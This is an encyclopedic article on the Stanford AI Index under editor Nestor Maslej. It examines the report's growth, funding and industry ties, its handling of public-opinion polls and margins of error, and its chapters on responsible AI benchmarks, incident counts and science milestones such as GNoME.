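# The Stanford AI Index under Nestor Maslej, 2022 to 2025

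## The AI Index, Maslej's role and the growth of the report

The AI Index is a yearly report from Stanford University that gathers data on artificial intelligence (AI): research output, the performance of AI systems, investment and hiring, law, education and public attitudes. Stanford published the first edition in 2017, and its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) now publishes the report. Each edition is named for the year it comes out, and most of its data describe the year before. Nestor Maslej was research associate on the 2022 edition and edited the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. The report grew from 230 pages in 2022 to 502 in 2024.

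### Origins and readers

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Eric Horvitz, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and his wife Mary Horvitz set up and endowed at Stanford in 2014. AI100 says its panels return to the same questions every five years. The first panel reported in September 2016 on eight areas of city life that AI had begun to affect, according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* (2018).

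Five years is a long wait in this field, and Russ Altman, then AI100's faculty director, said in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that the study also needed "a more continuous set of collected metrics". Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, came up with the Index and assembled the first steering committee to oversee it: Ray Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. They hired one project manager, Calvin LeGassick. The first Index tracked at least 18 measures, including published papers, course enrolment, startups, job openings and media mentions.

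In *Towards the AI Index*, Shoham (2017) wanted to give a factual basis to the existing argument over whether AI would eliminate jobs or concentrate wealth. He conceded to Stanford News that the first Index was still very centred on the United States. According to AI100's *AI Index*, the Index began as an independent project under the AI100 umbrella. It later moved to HAI, which Stanford founded in 2019.

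HAI names five audiences for the report: policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. The mission statement has barely changed, though it promised "globally sourced" data in 2021 and 2022 and "broadly sourced" data in the three editions that Maslej edited. Before the 2021 edition, the staff surveyed more than 140 people in government, industry and academia. In response, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) included a longer chapter on technical performance, more data on diversity and ethics, and more comparisons between countries.

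### Maslej's posts

Daniel Zhang edited the 2021 and 2022 editions as "Research Manager and Editor in Chief", and Maslej joined him for the 2022 edition. The staff page of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* (2022) lists Maslej as a research associate, and the recommended citation puts him second, after Zhang. The acknowledgements name him as a contributor to all five chapters.

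A year later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gave Maslej Zhang's joint title and listed him first in the citation, with Loredana Fattorini in his old post of research associate. Both had the same posts in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). The citation in NISO's *2025 AI Index Report Now Available* (2025) again lists Maslej first, and the podcast host Ben Lorica, in *2025 Artificial Intelligence Index*, introduced him as research manager at HAI and editor-in-chief of that year's report. The OECD's profile page *Nestor Maslej* notes that his job also covered the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, an interactive website that compares countries' AI activity.

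Stanford split the joint title when Maslej stepped down. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Sha Sajadieh as "Lead and Editor-in-Chief" and Fattorini as research manager. Sajadieh came from product jobs at companies including Google and Netflix. Maslej stayed on as an affiliated researcher for the 2026 edition and contributed to five of its nine chapters. Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* still lists him in that role.

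### Growth, edition by edition

| Edition | Pages | Chapters | What changed in the chapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 230 | 5 | Education merged into the economy chapter; no diversity chapter |
| 2023 | 386 | 8 | Education separate again; diversity back; public opinion new |
| 2024 | 502 | 9 | "Technical AI Ethics" renamed "Responsible AI"; science and medicine new |
| 2025 | 456 | 8 | No diversity chapter |

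The first three page counts include the covers. A catalogue entry lists Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) at 456 pages, while a library record lists the same work as Stanford University's *The AI Index 2025 Annual Report* (2025), at 457 pages.

Starting the count in 2022 makes the growth in chapters look larger than it was. The 2021 edition had seven chapters, including separate ones on education and diversity. In 2022, Zhang's team merged education into the economy chapter and dropped the diversity chapter, although the research chapter kept some demographic data from a workshop for women in machine learning. So two of the three chapters added in 2023 had already appeared in 2021. Only two subjects got a chapter for the first time under Maslej: public opinion in 2023, and science and medicine in 2024.

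The Index seems to have grown mainly by going further into subjects it already covered, though page counts depend on layout as well as content. Going by the tables of contents, the chapters grew by 141 pages between 2022 and 2023. Coverage of the economy and education grew by 62 pages, from 33 to 95, while the new chapters on diversity and public opinion added 48 between them. In 2024 the chapters grew by another 107 pages, including 30 in technical performance and 29 in the new science and medicine chapter.

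The 2025 edition was the first under Maslej to be shorter than the one before it. It no longer had a diversity chapter, which had taken up 24 pages in 2024, and this could explain about half of the drop. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) lists the eight remaining chapters without giving a reason for the change. The 2026 edition still covers diversity, with material on gender gaps among AI researchers in its research and development chapter. It also splits science and medicine into two chapters, which brings the total back to nine.

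### How an edition is made

In 2024 the permanent staff consisted of only Maslej and Fattorini, who worked with three graduate students, 11 undergraduates and five affiliated researchers. The full team had grown from seven people in 2022 to 15 in 2023 and 21 in 2024. Undergraduates accounted for 11 of the 14 places added since the 2022 edition, which had none.

Much of the report's data comes from outside organisations. Stanford HAI thanked 18 of them for data in 2024, compared with ten in 2022. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Epoch, a research group that tracks AI models, contributed to the chapter on research and development. LinkedIn, the job-market analysts Lightcast, the consultancy McKinsey and the data company Quid contributed to the chapter on the economy. Each chapter has its own list of contributors, ranging from nine names for responsible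 AI to about thirty for research and development. Only four people appear in every list for 2024: Maslej, Fattorini, Perrault and Vanessa Parli of HAI.

Once an edition is published, anyone can download its raw data and charts from a public Google Drive folder. Under the licence, people may copy and share the report with credit but may not publish altered versions.

The 2024 edition also has a note on the use of AI in the writing. The authors wrote the original text themselves, then used OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to tighten and copy-edit the drafts. The 2026 edition has a similar note and adds that its images are AI-generated.

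### Who decides what

When the Index prints a supplier's figure, the supplier has usually decided what the figure measures. The 2023 edition's numbers on US government spending on AI came from Govini, a company that sells data on defence technology. Govini drew up its own list of AI categories, used machine learning to sort federal contracts and grants into them, and had its own specialists check the result. Maslej could choose whether to print such a series and how to describe it, but Govini defined "AI spending". Pollsters likewise decide what their surveys measure, and for the Ipsos and Pew polls the appendix refers readers to the pollsters' own publications for the methods.

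The staff compiled other figures themselves. To count AI laws for the 2022 edition, Stanford HAI staff searched the legislative websites of 25 countries for the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language. They counted national laws that had passed and left out regulations. India's site could only search titles, so they used Google instead. This method gives a law that mentions AI once the same weight as a law entirely about AI. The following year the staff widened the search to 127 countries. The 2022 edition had reported 18 such laws for 2021 and the 2023 edition reported 37 for 2022, but these figures don't show that the number doubled, because the second covers about five times as many countries.

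The Index's private investment figures, which come from Quid, can change considerably between editions. The 2022 edition put the total for 2021 at $93.5 billion. (The co-directors' letter in the same edition gives $96.5 billion, apparently a slip, since only the lower figure fits the 103% rise also given in the letter.) The 2023 edition put the total for 2022 at $91.9 billion and called this a fall of 26.7%, which implies about $125 billion for 2021. It is safer to take a trend from a single edition, because combining the totals from these two would show almost no change where Stanford HAI reported the first fall in a decade.

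The steering committee's role is less clear. Stanford HAI (2026) says the committee "leads" the report, while Stanford University's profile page *Sha Sajadieh* says the editor manages the report's direction "alongside" the committee. Parli, who sits on the committee, has also led the Index as HAI's director of research, according to her Stanford HAI staff page. She and Perrault contributed to every chapter in 2024, so some committee members clearly do more than supervise. On this evidence, Maslej ran the staff, the selection of material and the drafting, within a direction he set jointly with the committee. This division of responsibility matters because many of the figures he later presented in public rested on definitions he had not written.

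### Funding and ties to industry

Companies that build AI have helped pay for the Index from the beginning. In 2017 the money came from AI100, Google, Microsoft and Toutiao, a Chinese news platform. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* (2024) listed five supporting partners: Google, OpenAI, Quid, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation. The list gives no amounts. Quid also supplied some of the Index's data.

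The committee has similar ties. Of its eleven members in 2024, five gave a company among their affiliations:

- Jack Clark, Anthropic
- James Manyika, Google
- Juan Carlos Niebles, Salesforce
- Yoav Shoham, AI21 Labs
- Terah Lyons, JPMorgan Chase

Clark is the most prominent case. He co-chaired the committee from 2019 to 2024, and for most of Maslej's time he was also a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models the Index compares with those of its rivals. The acknowledgements name him as a contributor to every chapter in 2022 and 2023, and to the chapters on technical performance and responsible AI in 2024. He now has emeritus status. Manyika was at the McKinsey Global Institute, another data supplier, when the 2021 edition came out, and had moved to Google by the next one. He contributed to the economy chapter in all three editions from 2022 to 2024, and to the science and medicine chapter in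 2024. The acknowledgements cover "data, analysis, advice, and expert commentary" without distinguishing between them, so they do not show what either man did. Industry is still represented among the committee's co-chairs by Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce Research.

HAI calls the Index an independent initiative. In the introduction to the 2026 edition, it acknowledges that organisations with a stake in AI's success produce much of the field's data, and gives this as a reason for neutral measurement. The ties appear to have drawn no published criticism of the Index itself. Nothing in the record of funders and committee members shows that any of them changed a result, and at least one prominent finding was unwelcome to several of them. One of the 2024 edition's main takeaways was a complaint that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tested their models against different responsible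 AI benchmarks, which made the models' risks hard to compare.

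## Surveys in the public opinion chapter

Stanford HAI added the public opinion chapter in 2023, arguing that decisions about how to develop, regulate and use AI should take account of what people think of it. In his launch article for Stanford HAI, *2023 AI Index* (2023), Maslej listed opinion trends among the edition's new analysis. The staff republished results from three polls rather than running their own: an international poll by the market research company Ipsos, another by Lloyd's Register Foundation and Gallup, and an American one by the Pew Research Center. They also included a survey of AI researchers and Quid's analysis of social media posts.

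In the chapter's introduction, Stanford HAI acknowledged a "paucity of longitudinal survey data" on AI, meaning that hardly anyone had asked the same groups of people the same questions over a long period. The chapter could therefore compare countries from the start, but it had little data on change until Ipsos and Pew repeated their questions.

### Who asked what

Most of the international figures came from Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Ipsos questioned 19,504 adults online in 28 countries between 19 November and 3 December 2021. The sample was about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries, including the United States and China, and about 500 in each of the others, including India, Saudi Arabia and the Netherlands. Respondents read a definition of AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence".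 They then said how far they agreed with eight statements, including that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". Stanford HAI dates these results to 2022, the year Ipsos published them.

Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity, worked with Gallup to poll 125,911 people in 121 countries in 2021. They asked whether AI would "mostly help or mostly harm" people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. Worldwide, 39% said it would mostly help, 28% said it would mostly harm, and 30% had no opinion, didn't know or refused to answer. Stanford HAI did not report how Gallup reached these people.

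Pew asked 10,260 members of its American panel how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Of these, 18% were more excited than concerned, 37% more concerned than excited, and 45% felt both equally. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, which gives nearly every American adult a chance of selection (Pew Research Center, 2025). In the 2025 surveys, members answered online or by phone.

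### Benefits and drawbacks

Stanford HAI opened the 2023 chapter's highlights by reporting that 78% of respondents in China saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, compared with 35% in the United States. The next two editions used later waves of the same poll, Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) and Ipsos (2024). The table gives the share who agreed in each wave; a dash means Ipsos published no result.

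| Country | Late 2021 (2023 edition) | Mid-2023 (2024 edition) | Spring 2024 (2025 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 78% | – | 83% |
| Saudi Arabia | 76% | – | – |
| India | 71% | 65% | 62% |
| Indonesia | – | 78% | 80% |
| Thailand | – | 74% | 77% |
| Germany | 37% | 42% | 47% |
| France | 31% | 37% | 41% |
| Canada | 32% | 38% | 40% |
| United States | 35% | 37% | 39% |
| Netherlands | 33% | 43% | 36% |
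| Average of all countries polled | 52% | 54% | 55% |

Maslej used the survey's third wave in Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) to contrast China, Indonesia and Thailand with Canada, the United States and the Netherlands. Sampling error cannot explain gaps of 40 points, but it could explain movements of a few points between waves.

### Did American optimism rise?

In its summary of the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI wrote that optimism had "grown significantly" since 2022 in several countries that had been sceptical, and listed the United States among them with a rise of four points. Ipsos questioned about 1,000 Americans in each wave. For two independent random samples of that size, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

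1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 1,000 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points

The two terms under the square root measure how much each percentage would vary from one sample to the next, and the factor of 1.96 widens the result to cover 95% of that variation. The rise of four points is just short of the margin, so the two samples are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 8.2. American opinion may well have become more favorable, but these polls don't establish it by the usual standard.

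The rise from 35% to 39% is close to the margin of error, and rounding alone could put it on either side, since the unrounded rise could be anywhere from three to five points. The formula also makes the poll look more precise than it is, because it treats an online panel as a random sample. Ipsos puts the precision of a poll of 1,000 people at plus or minus 3.5 points, which implies a margin of about 4.9 points on the difference between two such polls. The other rises on Stanford HAI's list (ten points in Germany and France, eight in Canada and Great Britain) exceed both margins.

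A change that passes this test may still not last. In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI highlighted the Netherlands for the largest shift among the less enthusiastic Western countries, from 33% to 43%. With about 500 Dutch respondents per wave, the margin is about six points, so the rise passes. But in the next wave the figure fell seven points, which also passes. Anyone who compares two dozen countries and reports the one that moved most will tend to pick a country where chance has exaggerated the movement.

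### Rising nervousness in the 2024 edition

Much larger changes appeared between the first two Ipsos waves. The share of respondents who expected AI to affect their lives dramatically in the next three to five years rose from 60% to 66%, and the share who were nervous about AI products rose from 39% to 52%. Nervousness grew in every country that Ipsos polled both times. Stanford HAI described this as a change over the last year, but the two waves were 18 months apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between, which is a plausible cause, though two polls cannot separate its effect from that of other events. Attitudes have moved little since the second wave, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026).

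The averages for the two waves cover different countries. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia dropped out after the first wave, and six countries joined, including Indonesia and Thailand. This seems to have had little effect on the size of the changes. Across the 24 countries that Stanford HAI charted for both waves, nervousness rose by an average of 11.7 points and the expectation of profound change by 6.8. Those averages match the rises of 12 and 7 points in Ipsos's results tables, but Stanford HAI reported rises of 13 and 6.

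In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI also rose, from 37% in 2021 to 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. Pew had more than 10,000 respondents in 2021 and about 11,000 in 2023, so the margin of error on the difference between those years is only about 1.3 points. Ipsos used a separate sample and a different question, and found that nervousness among Americans rose from 52% to 63%. Because two pollsters with different methods agree, growing American unease is probably the best-supported trend in the chapter. The share of Americans who see more benefits than drawbacks was flat or rose slightly, so the questions about unease and benefits clearly measure different things.

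Stanford HAI had weaker evidence for calling the public "pessimistic about AI's economic impact". It cited the 37% who expected AI to improve their job, the 34% who expected it to help the economy and the 32% who expected it to improve the job market. But respondents could also answer that things would stay the same. A year later, Ipsos again found that 37% expected AI to improve their job, while only 16% expected it to make their job worse. "Pessimistic" fits views of the job market better, since more people in the 2023 survey expected AI to hurt it than to help it.

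The 2024 edition also had a new poll from the University of Toronto. In October and November 2023, researchers collected 23,882 responses in 12 languages across 21 countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, which were missing from the Ipsos waves. They surveyed more than 1,000 people per country and used census targets for the make-up of each sample. The questions ranged from job losses and state regulation to whether people would trust AI to help with dating or grocery shopping, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*. Of all respondents, 63% had heard of ChatGPT. Of these, 17% used it daily and another 36% weekly, so about a third of all respondents used it at least weekly. That share could be lower, because Stanford HAI describes the group behind the usage figures both as people familiar with ChatGPT and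 as its users.

The chapter first included Quid's social media data in 2023, when it covered 2.74 million posts. The 2024 edition puts the number of posts at "over 7 million" in the text and 6.69 million in the appendix. Quid uses software to sort posts into positive and negative, then gives each AI model a score from −100 to +100. GraphCast, DeepMind's weather forecasting system, scored 94 in late 2023, although its share of the conversation about AI rounded to zero. The sample posts in the two editions include some from *Science* magazine, the news site VentureBeat and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The scores seem to reflect publicity at least as much as public opinion.

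### Whom the polls reach, and what agreement means

In 12 of the 28 countries in the first wave, Ipsos's samples were more urban, more educated or better off than the population. Ipsos advises readers to treat these results as the views of the more "connected" part of society. The eight countries with the most favourable answers on benefits and drawbacks, from China down to Chile, are all among these 12. Averaged across countries, 59% of highly educated respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of the least educated, so the skew probably raised the eight countries' scores. But that 14-point difference is unlikely to account for the 43-point gap between China and the United States.

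Younger respondents were also more favourable. Ipsos found that 57% of people under 35 saw more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of its three age groups. In the 2023 chapter, Stanford HAI printed 47%, apparently a copying error, and then wrongly reported that people under 35 were less positive on this point than those aged 35 to 49.

The share of Indian respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI fell from 71% in 2021 to 62% in 2024, but Ipsos also changed how it surveyed them. In 2021 it questioned about 500 Indians, all online. Ipsos' *Global Views on AI* notes that the survey in India was hybrid by 2023, and in 2024 Ipsos interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face. The fall may reflect a change in opinion or a change in who was surveyed.

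The Gallup and Ipsos results conflict. In Gallup's poll, Northern and Western Europe was among the most hopeful regions and Southern Africa among the least. In the Ipsos poll, France, the Netherlands and Germany were near the bottom, while South Africa was well above them at 57%. Gallup asked about harm over 20 years, Ipsos asked about products and services, and the two polls reached different kinds of people, so either the questions or the samples could explain the conflict. Stanford HAI printed both sets of results without commenting on it. Better samples have since become available for some countries. In 2025, Pew Research Center ran nationally representative surveys in 24 countries outside the United States, using the phone in Germany, Japan and several others.

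Even with perfect samples, "agree" might not mean the same thing in every country. In 2021, Japan had the lowest share of respondents who were nervous about AI products, at 20%, but also the lowest share who said they understood AI. The Japanese may be unusually calm about AI, or they may be reluctant to agree with statements in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that researchers often use "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably although they refer to different things. It also found that people's views depend heavily on culture and on what the AI is for. Respondents asked about "products and services" in general each have to decide which ones to think of.

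Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the list of countries surveyed has kept changing. It puts the average share of respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks at 59% in 2025, up from 55% in 2024, and includes figures for China that Ipsos may not have published in its own reports.

### The survey of AI researchers

The 2023 chapter included a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. A group of American academics, whom Stanford HAI credits as "Michael et al.", ran it in May and June 2022. Of the 480 people who completed it, 68% had written at least two recent papers for the Association for Computational Linguistics, a professional body in the field. The questions covered the state of NLP, ethics, whether language models understand language, and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with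 human-level abilities in all areas. Counting those who agreed only weakly, 77% thought private firms had too much influence, 67% thought most NLP was dubious science, and 73% thought AI could soon lead to revolutionary change in society. Thirty-six percent thought AI decisions could cause a "nuclear-level catastrophe".

That phrase refers to the scale of the disaster, which IFLScience described more clearly as "on par with all-out nuclear war". The figure represents about 173 people from one branch of AI who chose to answer a widely distributed survey, so it is a weak guide to what AI researchers as a whole believe.

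Several news outlets credited the survey to Stanford. Fortune (2023) called it "a Stanford University survey", and Futurism wrote that HAI had conducted it. The Jerusalem Post also attributed it to HAI, then took "nuclear" literally and looked for an explanation in the Index's material on nuclear science. In an earlier Fortune piece, *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, Bove (2023) attributed the finding to "a new Stanford report", which is accurate but incomplete. In *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, written for Fox News, Koberg (2023) correctly said that the Index "highlights a study". IT-Online correctly described a team of American researchers polling the NLP community, but reported that more than a third of experts believed AI "will" cause such a catastrophe, when the researchers had asked only whether it could.

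## Reviews of research in the responsible AI and science and medicine chapters

The staff relied mostly on published research and public databases, rather than public opinion polls, for the chapters on responsible AI and on science and medicine, so they or the steering committee had to decide which papers, tests and incidents to include. The responsible AI chapter also includes the staff's own small study of what AI developers publish about the risks of their models.

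### From "Technical AI Ethics" to "Responsible AI"

The responsible AI chapter began in 2022 as "Technical AI Ethics". Helen Ngo, a research engineer at the AI company Cohere, wrote it with Ellie Sakhaee, a senior program manager at Microsoft. The 2021 edition had counted the ethical principles that companies and other organizations announced. In Stanford HAI's *The 2022 AI Index* (2022), Ngo said that writing nice-sounding principles was different from producing peer-reviewed research.

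Ngo and Sakhaee (2022), in *Technical AI Ethics*, gathered the measures researchers use for bias, toxic language and truthfulness. They separated benchmarks, which test every system on the same fixed data, from diagnostic metrics, which show how a system treats different groups of people in a particular use. They also counted the new measures published each year. Perspective API, a Google tool for detecting abusive comments, added seven to the 2017 total, one for each type of toxicity it scores.

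Ngo and Sakhaee's first highlight was that language models had become "more capable than ever, but also more biased". A model from 2021 with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produced 29% more toxicity than one with 117 million. They also reported that toxicity depended on training data. Models trained on filtered web text were far less toxic than those trained on unfiltered text. A model trained on a collection of e-books was surprisingly toxic, possibly because the collection included explicit romance novels. Ngo (2022), in *2022 AI Index Report*, called the chapter "a small facet" of the work on AI ethics.

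The 2024 edition broadened the chapter to four areas, which Stanford HAI defined roughly as follows:

- **Privacy and data governance:** people's right to confidentiality and to consent to the use of their data, and an organisation's rules for keeping data accurate and secure.
- **Transparency and explainability:** openness about how developers built a system, and the ability to understand why it made a decision.
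- **Security and safety:** protection against attack and misuse, and against unreliability and the possible dangers of advanced AI.
- **Fairness:** avoiding bias and discrimination.

Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, contributed to the broader chapter, which added a section on elections, a survey of companies and the study of developers' reporting. The staff also counted papers at six AI conferences. They found 213 on privacy and data governance in 2023 and called this "nearly double" the 92 of 2022. It was more than double, and the count had fallen from 150 in 2021 to 92 in 2022, so interest grew less steadily than they reported.

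### What developers reported

For the study of reporting, the staff chose one flagship model from each of five developers and checked which results the developer had published on nine general benchmarks, such as the knowledge test MMLU, and five responsible AI benchmarks. Of these five, TruthfulQA tests whether a model's answers are true, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen measure toxic output, and BOLD and BBQ measure bias.

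| Developer and model | General benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible AI benchmarks reported (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 6 | 2 |
| Meta, Llama 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Google, Gemini | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral AI, Mistral 7B | 9 | 0 |

OpenAI reported TruthfulQA and RealToxicityPrompts, Meta reported TruthfulQA, ToxiGen and BOLD, and Anthropic reported TruthfulQA and BBQ. Google reported two benchmarks, but not TruthfulQA. So no responsible AI benchmark covered more than three of the models. Stanford HAI concluded that "robust and standardized evaluations" of responsibility were "seriously lacking".

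The five developers had published 35 of 45 possible results on general benchmarks but only 9 of 25 on responsible AI benchmarks. Part of that gap may come from how the staff picked the benchmarks. Meta and Mistral AI reported results on all nine general benchmarks, which suggests that the staff chose ones developers already used. Elsewhere in the chapter, the staff tracked researchers' citations of the same five responsible AI benchmarks. Developers that preferred other tests got no credit for them, and all five developers said they had run further safety tests internally.

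The study measures what companies publish, which can be a poor guide to how safe their models are. The same chapter includes scores from DecodingTrust, a benchmark outside researchers use to test models for bias, privacy, resistance to manipulation and other qualities. Anthropic and OpenAI had each reported two of the study's five benchmarks, but Claude 2 scored 84.5 on DecodingTrust and GPT-4 scored 69.2. Mistral AI's column in the study is blank, which does not show whether Mistral 7B is dangerous.

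Stanford HAI suggested three possible reasons for the inconsistency: models might have become too capable for the older tests, new tests might be appearing without a reporting standard, or developers might be publishing only results that made their models look good. The last would be the most worrying, but readers can't tell from a table of published results what developers left out. In its summary of the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI still described standardised evaluations as rare among major developers, but it welcomed newer tests such as HELM Safety and AIR-Bench.

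### Problems with the benchmarks themselves

If all five developers had reported the same benchmarks, the results would have been easier to compare, but they might still have been misleading. BBQ asks multiple-choice questions that leave out information, so the right answer is often "unknown". A model's score therefore depends partly on how well it spots these trick questions, and a biased model can pass as unbiased, or the reverse. *AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (林, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers found that BBQ partly measures reading comprehension, that most safety benchmarks are in English, and that translated versions can be unreliable.

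*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, found weaknesses in how their creators defined what they were testing, chose the tasks and scored the answers. Reuel has continued to work on this subject since her time on the Index. In her talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, she complained that many benchmark creators don't explain how they turned a concept into test questions. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match.

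Some benchmarks have faults in individual questions, such as a wrong answer in the key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns in models' answers to flag suspect questions for people to check. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, also analyzes individual questions, to find out which abilities a benchmark draws on.

Outside testing could make the public less dependent on what developers choose to publish. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that by September 2026 several leading companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access, though, as its title suggests, access does not guarantee evidence. The 2024 finding still matters, but the remedy Stanford HAI proposed, a consensus on which benchmarks to report, now looks like only part of what is needed.

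### Incident counts

The 2023 edition reported that AI incidents had increased 26-fold since 2012, based on AIAAC, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI. For the 2024 edition, the staff switched to another public database, the AI Incident Database. Using it, Stanford HAI reported 123 incidents in 2023, up 32.3% from the year before and more than twenty times the number in 2013. The two long-term increases do not form one series because the databases have different rules for what to include.

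The count for a given year can also change within a single database. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI put the total for 2024 at 233 incidents, up 56.4% from 2023. That implies about 149 incidents in 2023, 26 more than the 2024 edition reported. Presumably people kept submitting incidents from 2023 after the staff took their count. If so, the count for the newest year in each edition tends to be too low.

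People become more likely to notice and report incidents as awareness of AI grows, and Stanford HAI acknowledged that earlier ones "may have been underreported". This makes the long-term rise look steeper than it was. The starting number was also very small. The count of 123 is more than twenty times the 2013 figure only because that figure was six at most. The real number of incidents has very probably grown, because people use AI much more, but neither the 26-fold nor the twentyfold figure is a good estimate of how much.

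A count also gives every incident the same weight. The 2024 chapter's examples include a Tesla that detected a pedestrian on a crosswalk but failed to slow down, and sexually explicit fake images of Taylor Swift that had over 45 million views before X removed them. The Swift images appeared in January 2024, too late to be among the 123 incidents that Stanford HAI used them to illustrate. Judging whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use would also require knowing how often people use it, which the database does not record.

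### The survey of companies

The 2024 chapter also drew on the *Global State of Responsible AI* survey, which Stanford researchers ran with the consultancy Accenture in February and March 2024. Respondents came from more than 1,000 organisations, each with revenue of at least $500 million, across 20 countries and 19 industries. They selected which of 14 listed risks were relevant to their organisation's use of AI and reported which safeguards it had adopted.

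Stanford HAI called privacy and data governance the leading concern "across the globe". Its chart shows this for Asia, Europe and Latin America, but in North America privacy, chosen by 42% of respondents, trailed security (49%), reliability (47%) and transparency (43%). The gaps are small, but the North American results don't support a claim about the whole world. Fairness came last in every region, at 20% in North America.

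Most organisations had fully adopted at least one safeguard for the risks they considered relevant, but only 25% in Asia, 18% in Europe and 17% in North America had adopted more than half of the safeguards in the survey. The companies reported this themselves, and nobody inspected the safeguards. A company that knows little about its risks may also select fewer of them, and so appear to have less to fix.

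The sample leaves out small and medium-sized firms, which may have fewer specialists to work on such safeguards. Accenture also sells advice on adopting AI, so it stood to gain from a finding that large companies have much left to do. There is no sign that this changed the results. But the full survey report was not due until May 2024, a month after the Index came out, so early readers had to rely on the Index's summary and appendix.

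### The science and medicine milestones

The science and medicine chapter, new in 2024, has three main kinds of content: milestones, test scores and counts of medical devices. The steering committee chose the milestones, six in science and five in medicine, according to the AI Index's *Science and Medicine* (2024). The best known of the scientific ones are:

- **GraphCast**, which produces a ten-day global weather forecast in under a minute. In the comparison that the Index printed, its errors were smaller than those of HRES, a leading conventional system.
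- **AlphaDev**, which found shorter sequences of instructions for sorting small sets of items. Programmers added some of them to a standard library for the language C++.
- **GNoME**, which predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures.

The evidence for these systems varies. GraphCast's forecasts can be checked against the weather that followed and a rival's forecasts for the same days. AlphaDev's improvement was easy to verify but sometimes small. It sorts three items in 17 instructions instead of 18, and five items in 42 instead of 46. According to the chapter's text, AlphaDev also found a shorter method for four items, but the chart gives 28 instructions for both AlphaDev and the human benchmark.

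Google and its subsidiary DeepMind produced four of the six scientific milestones, including a flood-forecasting system. James Manyika of Google sat on the committee that chose them. Stanford HAI's acknowledgements also list Remi Lam, the GraphCast paper's first author, as a contributor to the chapter. Google is a leader in this kind of research, so an independent panel might well have made similar choices. But the chapter gives no selection criteria, so the choices are hard to judge.

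The science and medicine chapter's first highlight is that scientific progress "accelerates even further, thanks to AI". A list of successes cannot establish this because it has no measure of how fast science was moving before. It also leaves out failed projects, so it gives no success rate. The list is better evidence that AI can produce useful results in several fields than that AI has sped up science as a whole.

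A team from RAISE Health, a collaboration between Stanford Medicine and HAI, expanded the chapter for the 2025 edition. Russ Altman, who helped lead the work, compared the 2024 version to a biopsy and the new one to a "review of systems", the whole-body check doctors use to avoid missing anything (Stanford HAI's *AI in Science and Medicine* (2025)). The wider coverage reduces the risk that a few odd choices dominate the chapter. Altman also cited the two 2024 Nobel prizes for AI-related work as proof that the advances were real, though these are again examples of success.

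### The dispute over GNoME

GNoME drew the most serious published criticism of any of the milestones. Google's researchers used it to predict which crystals would be stable, meaning unlikely to break down into other compounds. Of the 2.2 million structures, they put about 380,000 in the most stable group. The AI Index printed the larger number and wrote that GNoME had "unveiled" these structures, without making clear that nearly all of them were only predictions.

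In an April 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined a sample of the 380,000 proposed compounds. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many were close relatives of known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. The Index came out the same month, so its staff could hardly have taken the critique into account.

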